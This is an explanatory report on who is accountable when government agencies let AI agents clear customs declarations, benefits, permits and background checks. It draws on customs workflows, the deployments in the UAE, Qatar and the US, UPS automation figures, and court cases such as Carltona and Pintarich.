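# Accountability when government agencies let AI agents clear transactions

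## What happens when an agency lets an AI agent clear a transaction?

A clearance is an official act that lets a transaction proceed. Customs officers release containers, benefits offices pay claims, city departments grant building permits and vetting units approve background checks. Officials used to clear each file themselves. Government agencies then moved much of the routine work to software, and some have begun to give it to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions along the way. It can read an application, look up the applicant's record, request a missing document and issue the approval without an official opening the file.

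An agency rarely builds its AI agent alone. The developer is whoever builds, configures or updates the agent. This could be the company that trained the underlying model, the integrator that connected the agent to the agency's databases, or the vendor of the platform it runs on, and these can be three separate firms.

Customs is a good place to study this arrangement because law defines each step, software already does much of the work, and the volume is very high. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Customs Organization (WCO) count of more than one billion declarations a year.

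### One declaration, from filing to audit

Suppose a shop imports plastic filament for 3D printers. The shop or its broker files a goods declaration. The World Customs Organization's *Definitions* (2008), a chapter of the customs treaty known as the Revised Kyoto Convention, describes this as a statement that indicates the customs procedure for the goods and gives the details customs requires. Value, origin and tariff code matter most because the duty depends on them.

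Choosing the right tariff code takes expertise. The code comes from the Harmonized System, a product nomenclature that more than 200 customs administrations use. Zhang and colleagues place a 1.75 mm filament made of polylactic acid in heading 39.16, with other plastic monofilaments, because the notes to the plastics chapter put form before material. A filer who misses the note would declare subheading 3907.70, which seems right because it covers polylactic acid, but is wrong for the filament.

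World Trade Organization rules, reproduced in the World Customs Organization's *Release and clearance of goods*, require members to accept import documents before the goods arrive so that processing can start early. Software may also have prepared those documents. At UPS, the share of US-bound packages that went through without human review rose from 21% in March 2025 to 90% by September, according to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026).

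The agency's system then checks whether the declaration is complete and whether the supporting documents meet the conditions. It estimates risk by comparing the declaration with watch lists, usual prices and the trader's record. On that basis customs releases the goods, holds them until the trader supplies more information, or physically inspects them. The convention defines clearance as completing all the formalities, and release as the act that puts the goods at the trader's disposal. Release is the decisive moment because once the filament is in the shop's storeroom, customs can still demand more duty but has lost its easiest chance to stop the goods.

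A case stays open after customs releases the goods. In the United States, the importer must file an entry within 15 calendar days of importation, and customs has five days to detain or release the goods, according to *Clearing Customs*, a law-book chapter. An importer who files the entry summary separately must submit it and pay the duty within ten working days after entry. Liquidation, the final assessment of duty, follows on a 314-day cycle. Until then, federal regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, treat the goods as "released conditionally". The importer can also correct certain summaries electronically before liquidation, a procedure that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) traces to a test it announced in 2011.

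Many customs entries are closed without a review. An entry liquidates either because officials completed a review or because they decided not to make one, according to *U.S. Customs Entry Process & Lifecycle*, a guide from the customs broker GHY. Customs can later audit the trader's books, but it rarely does. US customs completed 417 audits in fiscal 2024 and 465 in fiscal 2025, when audits brought in $235.5 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. The agency processed 105,103 entries of merchandise on a typical day in fiscal 2024, or about 38 million over the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tariffs, smuggling, and the US-Mexico border wall*. One audit can cover many entries, so these numbers don't give an audit rate, but they suggest that auditors never look at most entries.

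### From fixed rules to agents

Customs administrations have automated this sequence in stages. *Agentic AI and the Intelligence Revolution at Borders* (Ciss, 2026) distinguishes three generations of technology. Ciss heads Webb Fontaine, which sells customs software, and so has an interest in presenting the third generation as progress, but academic researchers make similar distinctions.

The first generation consists of electronic declarations and fixed rules. For example, an official decides that customs should stop any filament declared below a certain price per kilogram, and an engineer codes the rule. An investigator who later wants to know why a shipment went through can read that rule. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, class such systems as hand-coded. Their examples are the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas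 and California, which typically failed because someone had coded a rule incorrectly. When thousands of rules interact, a reader may be unable to follow them even if each one is readable.

Rules also become outdated. Ciss reports that adding a new enforcement priority to the code takes weeks, sometimes months, while sanctions lists and fraud schemes keep changing. The US Internal Revenue Service had a related problem when it tried rule-based "expert systems" for tax audits, as human auditors frequently had to interpret the results, according to the World Customs Organization's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025), a report that China Customs funded.

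The second generation uses statistical risk scores instead of rules written by people. A program learns from past inspections which combinations of goods, price, origin and trader tended to go with fraud, then scores each new declaration so officers can start with the most suspicious. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes an example from Lithuania, where customs analysts have up to 30 minutes to judge the X-ray images of a whole train of around 60 wagons. Software scores the images and marks suspicious spots, and an analyst always makes the final decision.

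Such a score can only be as good as the inspections it is based on, and inspectors open few shipments. *GraphFC* (2023), a paper on detecting undervalued imports, assumes that customs has verified only a small fraction of transactions. When a shipment isn't inspected, the database records that the goods went through but not whether they should have.

An agent takes actions as well as making predictions. To handle the filament declaration, it could read the invoice, find that the declared code does not match the material, ask the broker for a data sheet, compare the price with earlier shipments and release the goods. It might take different steps for the next shipment. Rystrøm and colleagues define agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex and general goals, act with autonomy and affect their environment. They argue that oversight must therefore move from evaluating outputs afterwards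 to monitoring the process while it runs. They also note that agents usually run on general-purpose models, which outside companies often train, so the agency cannot fully inspect or control what it has deployed.

How much freedom the agent gets is a design choice. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work for China's customs administration, gave theirs very little. Their system classifies goods in six fixed stages:

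1. It extracts attributes such as material and function from the product description.
2. It retrieves about forty candidate headings from the tariff.
3. It cuts these to about ten on the heading texts alone.
4. It loads the legal notes and cuts the list to three, dropping any heading that a note excludes.
5. It descends to the six-digit subheadings.
6. It scores the remaining candidates and cites the notes that bear on the choice.

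A language model carries out each stage but cannot reorder the stages, so an officer can check them one at a time. On a benchmark of 632 products from an online marketplace, the system's first choice matched the reference code to six digits 64.2% of the time. The researchers reviewed the 226 disagreements by hand and concluded that a fair number of the reference codes may themselves break the classification rules.

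Researchers have also run this test on agents that plan their own steps, with the harder task of finding all ten digits. The best result that Zhang and colleagues cite is 46.8%, compared with 95% for experienced human experts. Several of those agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and newer models have since outperformed it, so the gap has probably narrowed.

Ciss says that "the officer decides" when an agency uses AI agents, but also lists processing routine declarations among the system's own tasks. If no officer opens a routine file, it is hard to see how an officer made the decision.

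### Why one kind of error stays silent

A wrong clearance lets through a transaction that the rules required the agency to stop, while a wrong refusal stops or penalises one that the rules allowed. If customs wrongly holds the filament, the shop knows at once and can file an appeal, which the World Customs Organization defines as the means by which a person who is directly affected and feels aggrieved seeks redress. A shop that under-declared its filament and got it through has no grievance, and usually nobody else knows there is anything to complain about.

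*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) builds an economic model on this asymmetry. An official with imperfect information decides whether to grant a benefit. The applicant knows the right answer. A superior can learn it only through a costly investigation, and uses complaints to decide where to look. Applicants who wrongly receive the benefit don't complain, so investigations tend to miss that error. The official is penalized when an investigation finds a mistake, and so also has a reason to say yes when the correct answer is no. In the model, the best response is to act on fewer complaints than would otherwise make sense and to check more of the cases in which nobody complained.

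Some evidence for the pull towards leniency comes from the Los Angeles police, who began investigating every complaint against officers in 1998, up from 50 to 70 percent before. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001, according to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, which summarises Prendergast's follow-up study. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the fall is in the direction the model predicts.

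An AI agent has no career to protect, but the people who maintain it can introduce the same tilt toward leniency. If the agency and the developer learn of errors mainly from complaints, nearly every error they hear about is a wrong refusal, and nearly every correction makes the agent more lenient. They learn of wrong clearances only when someone looks for them or when an outsider, such as a competitor who loses sales to undervalued imports, has a reason to report them.

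### What it means to answer for a clearance

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which often treats accountability as a synonym for good government, and we can check whether a real arrangement meets it.

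Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as a minister having to resign or an official losing their reputation on television. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, since an agency can publish a great deal that no forum ever examines.

The actor in this account is an official or an organisation. Software can produce an explanation, but it cannot lose its job or pay a fine, so a person or body must answer for each clearance an agent issues. The forum also needs a reason to question the actor. A trader with a grievance provides one, but after a wrong clearance somebody must first discover the error.

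### The case for automating

Agencies still have strong reasons to automate, and the most obvious is volume. US customs handled 3.8 million low-value shipments on a typical day in fiscal 2024, in addition to its ordinary entries, according to the Washington Examiner. Reading that many declarations at one minute each would take about 7,900 people working eight-hour days. The paperwork is also growing. A new rule indefinitely suspends the exemption for postal imports worth $800 or less and creates an entry process for mail, according to GAO's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress.

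Delay costs traders money. In September 2026, Vivek Chaturvedi, who chairs India's customs board, called for faster adoption of AI to cut transaction costs and the cost of cargo waiting for release (IANS, *AI, real-time analytics key to reducing Customs transaction costs*, 2026). Guam's customs agency still keeps only paper records of transactions, and officials told GAO that this limits efficiency and may make the data less reliable and reduce revenue.

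Software can also decide similar cases the same way, where two officers might differ. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), which replaces the bloc's customs code and establishes a common customs authority, is partly meant to make decisions consistent across offices. The reform should harmonise procedures and eventually give traders a single entry point in place of many national systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). But consistent software also repeats its mistakes, so an agent that misapplies the note on filament may misclassify every importer's filament until someone notices.

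Ciss, crediting the WCO and the International Monetary Fund, argues that less human contact at routine decision points reduces exposure to corruption. This is plausible because an officer who never handles a file cannot take a bribe to treat it favourably. But some of the opportunity for bribery moves to whoever can change the agent's settings, and that person can affect thousands of files at once.

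Ciss puts the automation rate of machine-learning classification tools, meaning the share of cases they handle without a person, as high as 95% or more, depending on data quality. This rate doesn't measure how many of those cases the tools handle correctly.

### An invented customs office

Suppose a customs office receives 100,000 declarations a day. That is close to the US figure and somewhat above Canada's. The Canada Border Services Agency's *The CBSA's 2025 year in review* lists 30.7 million releases of goods, or about 84,000 a day. An AI agent clears 95,000 of the office's declarations alone and passes the other 5,000 to officers, and 0.5% of the agent's clearances are wrong.

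95,000 × 0.005 = 475 wrong clearances a day

Over a year that makes about 173,000. The 95,000 and the 0.5% are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real agency.

An agent that is right 99.5% of the time may well do better than the people it replaced. If officers had wrongly cleared 1% of the same declarations, they would have made 950 errors a day, twice as many as the agent. But the office can't know this unless it has measured both error rates. The agent's errors are also hard to find by sampling. An official who drew 200 of its clearances at random and reworked each from the original documents would expect to find only one error. The error rate also doesn't measure how much harm the 475 daily errors do. Most might be filament under the wrong code, with a little duty unpaid, but one might be a shipment of weapon parts.

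## Which governments already do this, and how much do people still check?

Several governments have announced AI agents for official work, but few have said publicly what those agents may do without an official. Abu Dhabi's customs office comes closest, with a system that lets importers clear ordinary goods themselves. In the United States, federal agencies have mostly described agents that flag problems or prepare files for a person, who then decides. The best figures on unreviewed customs work come from UPS, a private company that files declarations but has no power to release goods.

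### The Emirati plan to move half of government to agents

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The stated purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said AI models could already run a series of actions without human intervention and evaluate the results.

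During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole agencies on their ability to adopt agents, their speed in implementing the new standards and their mastery of AI tools. The plan also calls for a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact, but the announcement doesn't mention error rates. A minister who moves a permit service to an agent can report progress at once. Measuring how many permits the agent wrongly grants takes staff and time, and might delay the launch. Applicants who wrongly receive a permit won't complain, so the minister's assessment could look good even if the agent makes many of these errors.

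The Cabinet later approved a framework in which each ministry or agency forms a team under its own minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The team must move at least half of the services and operations to agents, and it sets the targets and indicators for evaluating the move. The leaders being assessed therefore help choose the measures, as often happens in government. A conscientious team could choose error rates as an indicator, but the framework's published outline does not require it to.

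The agents the government has launched so far sound more modest than the plan. The government presented the first four in May, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes most of them as help for staff. One supports procurement teams, one gives customer service staff quick access to information, and one manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. The fourth, for tax audits, verifies data and speeds up reviews. It comes closest to clearing transactions, because a tax return that passes an audit stands. The description doesn't make clear whether an auditor signs off on each result.

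In June the UAE government told about 50 federal entities to launch a service that uses an AI agent within 90 days. The schedule had three phases, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*: choose a service, design it, and plan its implementation. The last phase produces requirements and initial execution plans, so an entity could apparently finish on time without a working agent. Most of the ten priority areas were internal, such as human resources, procurement and facilities. The list also included internal audit, although it is one of the functions that could check the other agents.

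Middle East AI News reported that by September the project had completed its first phase, which was mostly training staff, surveying services and setting priorities. In the next phase, ministries would launch the services they had proposed. An official page from the same month (UAE Government, 2026) describes systems that make decisions and carry out authorised tasks, with "human support when needed". That phrase seems to refer to help for the person using the service. This is a different safeguard from having an official check the agent's decision before it takes effect, because an applicant who is happy with a wrong approval has no reason to ask for help.

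In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Seventeen companies and other partners have joined. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include training 80,000 employees, halving the time government operations take, and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. The last target is unclear. A service that already gets more than about 53% of its cases right can't become 90% more accurate, because the result would exceed 100%. The target might instead mean 90% fewer errors, which would cut an error rate of 5% to 0.5%. Either way, someone has to measure the starting error rate, and the article doesn't give one.

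The strategy may include a stronger check. According to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, with continuous audits by AI systems and human reviewers. How much this would help depends on how many decisions the human reviewers redo from the original evidence, and the article doesn't include that number.

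Outside observers doubt that half of government will soon run without people. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it counts services that AI merely assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thinks problems of trust, governance and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. If he is right, the UAE could meet its target while officials continue to make most of the difficult decisions. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC recommended sorting decisions in advance into those that software may take alone, those that need human review and those that people must lead. The April announcement contains no such list, so "50%" could describe very different amounts of human checking.

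### Customs agencies in Abu Dhabi, Qatar and the United States

Abu Dhabi Customs announced its Clearance.AI system in October 2025, before the federal plan. An importer of unrestricted goods scans the invoice and supporting documents with a phone, or uploads the files. The software extracts and verifies the data, completes the clearance request and notifies the parties concerned. The agency calls the service "self-clearance", which suggests that the goods can go through without an officer, although "completes" could mean that the software only fills in the request.

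Limiting the automated channel to unrestricted goods is sensible because it keeps out the most dangerous shipments. The limit works only if the software can tell which goods are restricted. An honest importer of plastic filament would presumably qualify, but so might a smuggler whose invoice lists restricted goods as plastic filament. Their documents would look the same, so catching the smuggler would take a scan, a tip or a physical inspection.

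Clearance.AI also compares declared values with local and global reference prices, checks the documents behind customs registration numbers, and analyses transactions after clearance to find discrepancies. The announcement mentions flagging cases for further review only in connection with registration numbers. It does not state whether an officer sees a self-clearance before the goods move.

The analysis after clearance could be valuable because it looks for errors that nobody complains about. But if it uses the same reference prices as the valuation tool, an undervalued shipment that passed the first check would probably pass the second. The agency's director general said the technology would help reduce human error. The announcement gives no error rate for the officers or the software, so readers cannot check that claim.

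Qatar has published much less. In April 2026 its General Authority of Customs announced in a social media post that it had adopted agentic AI in its customs system, Al Nadeeb. The agency expects the change to connect procedures, detect unusual patterns and make decisions more consistent "while maintaining human oversight", according to The Peninsula's *Qatar Customs adopts Agentic AI for smarter, efficient operations* (2026). The article does not report which steps the agent performs alone, which decisions an officer reviews or how often the agent is wrong, so "human oversight" could mean anything from an officer approving every release to a manager reviewing monthly totals.

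US Customs and Border Protection is still testing its agents. It has signed a two-year contract with Altana, a supply-chain mapping company, according to Axios' *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement*, which relied on Altana's account. The first phase screens hundreds of millions of line items from current and historical audit data. Customs will evaluate agents that predict and flag problems such as a wrong tariff code or a false country of origin. The contract also covers faster clearance for importers who verify their supply chains in advance and a programme for screening small packages.

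An agent that only flags shipments, rather than releasing them, can still contribute to wrong clearances, particularly if officers come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a shipment is fine. If the agent wrongly flags the filament, an officer can look at the file and release it. If the agent misses a false declaration, the shipment continues through the ordinary process, where another check might or might not stop it.

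Customs can measure such misses before it relies on the agent by testing it on transactions that auditors have already judged and counting how many of the known violations it overlooks. The result would apply best to the kinds of traders that auditors tend to select, and less well to the much larger number of entries that nobody has audited.

Customs also has a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, a New York company that automates trade compliance. The agency can study the screening tools that Tru's commercial customers use, which capture product information that normal filings omit. Those customers gain confidence because customs uses the same data and interprets the rules the same way, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*. Janet Labuda, a customs consultant at the shipping company Maersk, told clients who worried about the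 data that they would at least be "on the same sheet of music" as customs.

This helps honest importers, who face fewer surprises when they know how customs will read a rule. It also makes the two checks less independent. If the importer's tool gives the filament the wrong code and customs uses a tool with the same flaw, the customs tool will confirm the code, and nobody will have a reason to look further. Labuda thinks companies should use the tools to ask more questions about a transaction, which would reduce this danger.

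People and conventional systems at US customs still check a great deal after release. Reviews of entry summaries recovered about $35 billion from importers in fiscal 2025, up from $667.6 million the year before, according to SupplyChainBrain. Tariffs also rose sharply in that period, so the increase doesn't show that errors became fifty times as common or that AI found them. But it suggests that reviewing entries after release can recover a lot of money.

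### The filing side at UPS

As a customs broker, UPS prepares declarations for its customers' packages and submits them to the agency. Its workload jumped after the United States ended the duty exemption for low-value imports on August 29, 2025. In response, UPS added AI agents to its brokerage operation, and its chief executive, Carol Tomé, told investors the results. The first two rows below are the company's figures as PYMNTS reports them, and the other two are calculated from them by multiplication.

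| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages a day that needed dutiable clearance | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Share without manual work | 21% | 90% |
| Packages a day without manual work | about 2,700 | about 100,800 |
| Packages a day with manual work | about 10,300 | about 11,200 |

UPS staff handled only about 9% more packages a day in September than in March, while the total number of packages grew almost ninefold. Software handled nearly all of the additional packages. If staff had continued to work on 79% of packages, they would have had to handle about 88,500 a day, and UPS would have had to hire many more people very quickly.

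The share of packages that staff reviewed fell from 79% to 10% because many more packages went through without review, not because UPS stopped reviewing packages it used to review. If 1% of the unreviewed declarations contained a serious mistake in both months (an invented rate), UPS would have sent customs about 27 such declarations a day in March and about 1,000 in September. Staff might also catch a larger or smaller share of all mistakes than before, depending on how well the software chooses which packages to pass to them.

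Like other automation rates, the 90% figure doesn't measure accuracy. Some reports use a looser measure. For example, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that UPS uses AI to "digitally process" more than 90% of its cross-border transactions, which could include packages that a person also reviewed.

None of these figures measures how often US customs released goods without an official looking at them. When UPS says it "cleared" a package without manual work, it means only that it finished its own part that way. Customs then decides whether to release the package, and can stop it whether or not a UPS employee prepared the declaration. An officer might still open one of the 100,800 files that no UPS employee worked on. But if customs also releases the package automatically, no person on either side has read the declaration.

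### Background checks

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates people who need a security clearance, which is permission to handle secret information. It wants AI to take over small parts of that work. At a conference in June 2026, the agency's analytics chief, Mark Nehmer, said the goal was for AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass the results to a person, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nehmer said of the faster times, "we're trying," although the headline suggests that the agency has already achieved them. *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role* (Developments Today) also describes the faster times as something that AI could deliver for parts of the process.

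Under this plan, human analysts review and approve a package of evidence. That is much more human involvement than in Abu Dhabi's self-clearance. Still, the software's small decisions can determine what the analyst sees. For example, the software might have to determine whether a court record belongs to the applicant or to someone with a similar name. If it wrongly discards the record, the analyst may approve a package that looks complete. To find the mistake, the analyst would have to search the original sources again, because even a careful reading of the package wouldn't reveal it.

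Britain already uses AI at a similar point in decisions about who may work with children and vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people to the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whether to bar them from such work. In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) cites a government transparency record showing that the service now attaches an AI-written summary to every referral, about 1,200 a month. Caseworkers read the summary first. If it leaves out or plays down an important allegation, the service could clear someone it should have barred. Illingworth found no published accuracy figures for the three models the service uses.

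The public can learn that the software exists and roughly how many cases it affects, but cannot judge how well it works. To measure this, the service could ask experienced caseworkers to read a random sample of full referrals without the summaries, then compare what they found important with what the models wrote.

### Benefits and permits

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing AI in decisions about what it will pay for. Its WISeR trial requires doctors and hospitals to request approval before providing selected services, a process called prior authorization. Private technology companies review the requests. The trial began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, the six states analysed in KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. Medicare planned to run it until 2031, according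 to ACP's *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025).

The software cannot refuse a request alone. Kaizen Automation, a vendor that writes about the trial, says a licensed clinician with relevant expertise must review and make every refusal, and it links this rule to concerns about private insurers. A 2024 Senate investigation found that the insurer Humana refused requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate while such insurers were introducing AI review tools.

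This rule makes sense for patients, because a wrong refusal can delay treatment that someone needs. But it puts the compulsory human check on refusals and leaves room for software to approve requests that no clinician has read. Early numbers from Texas show what such a check can find. About 62% of requests received approval at first, and the figure rose to 84% after physicians reviewed requests that had not, according to Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites The Washington Post. Out of 100 requests, then, 38 failed at first and 22 of those later succeeded:

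22 ÷ 38 ≈ 58%

If physicians reviewed all 38, they approved more than half. Not every reversal means the first result was a mistake, since a doctor may have sent more documents in the meantime. The Georgetown center also warns that the numbers cover one state and a short period. Still, they give a rough idea of how often a human disagrees with an initial refusal. They don't show how often a human would disagree with the 62 immediate approvals, which is where any wrong clearances would be.

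Later stages of the process follow the same pattern. Doctors and hospitals whose requests fail can send them to their regional Medicare contractor with a detailed rationale. If that fails too, they can provide the service anyway and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay, as the National Law Review explains. In the future, those with a good record may receive a "gold card" that exempts them from review. But Medicare plans to audit the technology companies, and auditors could find wrong approvals if they sample approved requests as well as refused ones.

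Extra checking is also making patients wait longer for care, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a critical report from Senator Cantwell's office with data from 16 hospitals in Washington state. The trial faces a lawsuit and possible repeal, so it may not last long enough to settle the question.

For permits, the evidence is mostly plans and claims about speed. In the fall of 2026, a federal technology fund put $10 million into a US Department of Agriculture project that will merge ten environmental review systems into one. AI will identify the applications that qualify for the fastest review. The fund expects the platform to process about 78% of these fast-track applications in "near real time" instead of weeks or months (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). If the software wrongly puts a harmful project on the fast track, the project could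 avoid the study that would have revealed the harm. Near-instant processing would also leave a reviewer very little time to notice the mistake.

The same fund is paying for agents at the State Department and AI at the Department of Transportation, and a person will review every automated decision in both projects. The systems will mainly answer help-desk requests, assist with research and sort complaints about airlines. Mistakes in this work usually matter less than a wrong permit, and an employee can often correct them the next day. Reviewing every decision may be difficult at scale, since the State Department project is supposed to save more than 100,000 hours of staff time a year.

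Virginia used AI agents to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing times by nearly 80%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). An agent that reads regulations can help the state find and remove unnecessary requirements, which would speed up permits even if officials still issued every permit themselves. We therefore can't tell from the time saved whether people check less than they used to, or whether permits are correct more or less often.

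PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies are planning trials of AI agents, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, and fewer than a third have a written procedure for shutting one down. These figures imply that at least one in six federal agencies is planning a trial without an oversight framework.

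## In law, who made the decision if no official looked at the case?

A statute that creates a public power usually gives it to a named office-holder, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a customs collector. If someone else uses the power, a court may treat the act as void, even if the office-holder would have made the same decision.

The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in 2020 to Gerry Adams, the former leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. In 1973 a junior minister had ordered his detention without trial, and a court later convicted him of trying to escape. The Supreme Court held that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to make detention decisions personally. Since the Secretary of State had never considered the case, the detention was unlawful, and the Supreme Court quashed the convictions.

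The invented customs office has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Its AI agent clears 95,000 declarations a day, 475 of them wrongly. If the agent has no legal power to release goods, the defect affects all 95,000 clearances, including the 94,525 correct ones, and an honest importer of filament would be holding goods that nobody had lawfully released.

### Can software act for a minister?

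In British law, a decision that an official makes under a minister's authority counts as the minister's own. The Court of Appeal explained why in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), after the wartime government requisitioned a food factory. A senior official had signed the notice, and the company objected that no minister had considered the matter. Lord Greene, giving the court's judgment, replied that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each one personally. The minister still answers to Parliament for the official's decision. Parliament can also hold the minister to account for giving important work to someone too junior to do it properly.

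Some of this reasoning fits software well. The customs office could not read 100,000 declarations a day without a very large staff, and the minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad AI agent just as for choosing a bad official. But Lord Greene was describing responsible officials who can use judgement and whom the department can discipline, while an AI agent holds no office in the department. The reasoning fits even less well if an outside company runs the agent, because Parliament passed a separate law in 1994 to let ministers authorise contractors to perform their functions.

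The Social Security Act 1998 allows an official, or a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make certain benefit decisions. Parliament would probably not have needed to mention computers if *Carltona* already covered software, although Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

The customs office might argue instead that its director made the decision in advance. This argument works fairly well for fixed rules. If the director orders the release of all filament declared above a certain price, the software only applies that choice. The argument is harder to make for an agent that picks its own steps, because the director approved a system and may have no view on how it should treat a particular shipment.

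Australia's federal drafting office is stricter. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises agencies that they need express legislative authority before a system makes a decision under legislation. It also warns that software may apply set criteria too rigidly to decisions that require judgement on the merits of each case. One of its examples is deciding whether to start an investigation, which resembles an agent's choice to release a shipment without sending it for inspection. The note is guidance for people preparing bills, not a statement of the law.

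An agency cannot supply the missing legal authority by giving the agent a login. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it acted under. They propose a registry that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. Registration would help a court find the person responsible, but that person would still need a statutory power to release the goods.

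### The officer who did not read his own letter

The best-known case on whether a decision needs a human mind is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Federal Court of Australia decided in 2018 and which involved a form letter. A taxpayer owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner had delegated the power to do so to a Deputy Commissioner. The deputy had authorised Mr Celantano, an officer in Hobart, to use it in the deputy's name.

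After speaking to the taxpayer, the officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it from another location, and he did not read it first. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if the taxpayer paid by January 30, 2015. The taxpayer showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office refused to cancel most of the interest. The taxpayer argued that the office had already cancelled it in the letter and could not decide again.

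All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured the taxpayer, but he still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much, and he had not meant the letter to mention interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but considered the circumstances unusual and unlikely to recur often.

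Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought such cases would arise more often as agencies automate. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. The letter was a decision under that test. An official who signs a mistyped letter without checking it is bound by it, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter.

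In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's test stands. The article *Deliberation and automation* argues that courts should interpret "decision" in a more flexible and modern way.

If the majority's test were applied literally to the customs office, the agent would make no decisions, because nobody reaches a conclusion about any of the 95,000 declarations. The office could then disown its 475 wrong clearances, but importers couldn't rely on correct clearances either. The less an agency's staff had looked at a case, the freer the agency would be to disown the outcome, which seems perverse.

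Courts might well avoid that result. The majority said its test was general and might not apply to every issue, and the case did not involve a statute that allows computers to decide. Kerr's approach would suit the customs office better, since importers and warehouses plainly treat an electronic release as a decision. But Kerr relied on the fact that an authorised officer had the file and typed in the details. Nobody did either at the customs office, so his test might show that there was a decision but not who made it.

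### Statutes that supply the missing official

Legislatures can solve this problem by declaring that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Australia has done so for customs. Section 126H of the *Customs Act 1901*, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, works in two steps:

1. The head of customs, called the Comptroller-General, may arrange to use computer programs for any decision that customs officials may or must make under the import and export parts of the Act. The programs must be "under the control of the Comptroller-General".
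2. When a program makes such a decision, the official who had the power "is taken to have" made it.

The section was still in force in the March 2026 version on the Federal Register of Legislation. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, dates a similar provision in the Migration Act to 2001.

If the invented office operated under section 126H, someone would legally count as having made each of its 95,000 clearances. Nobody could challenge a clearance merely because no human had considered the file, and a court could treat an unlawful clearance like any other unlawful official decision.

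However, the section does not identify an individual, so a wrong clearance might count as the decision of a collector who cannot be named and has never heard of the shipment. OPC now advises drafters to specify a person by position or title, usually a minister or agency head. This makes clear who must answer in court or parliament, but a minister who nominally makes 95,000 decisions a day can't explain any of them from memory.

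It is also uncertain how much control the Comptroller-General needs. Control is easy to show when customs staff write the rules, but harder when a vendor can update the model and change how the agent reads a tariff note. An importer or competitor could then argue that the program was no longer under the Comptroller-General's control, so the section did not apply.

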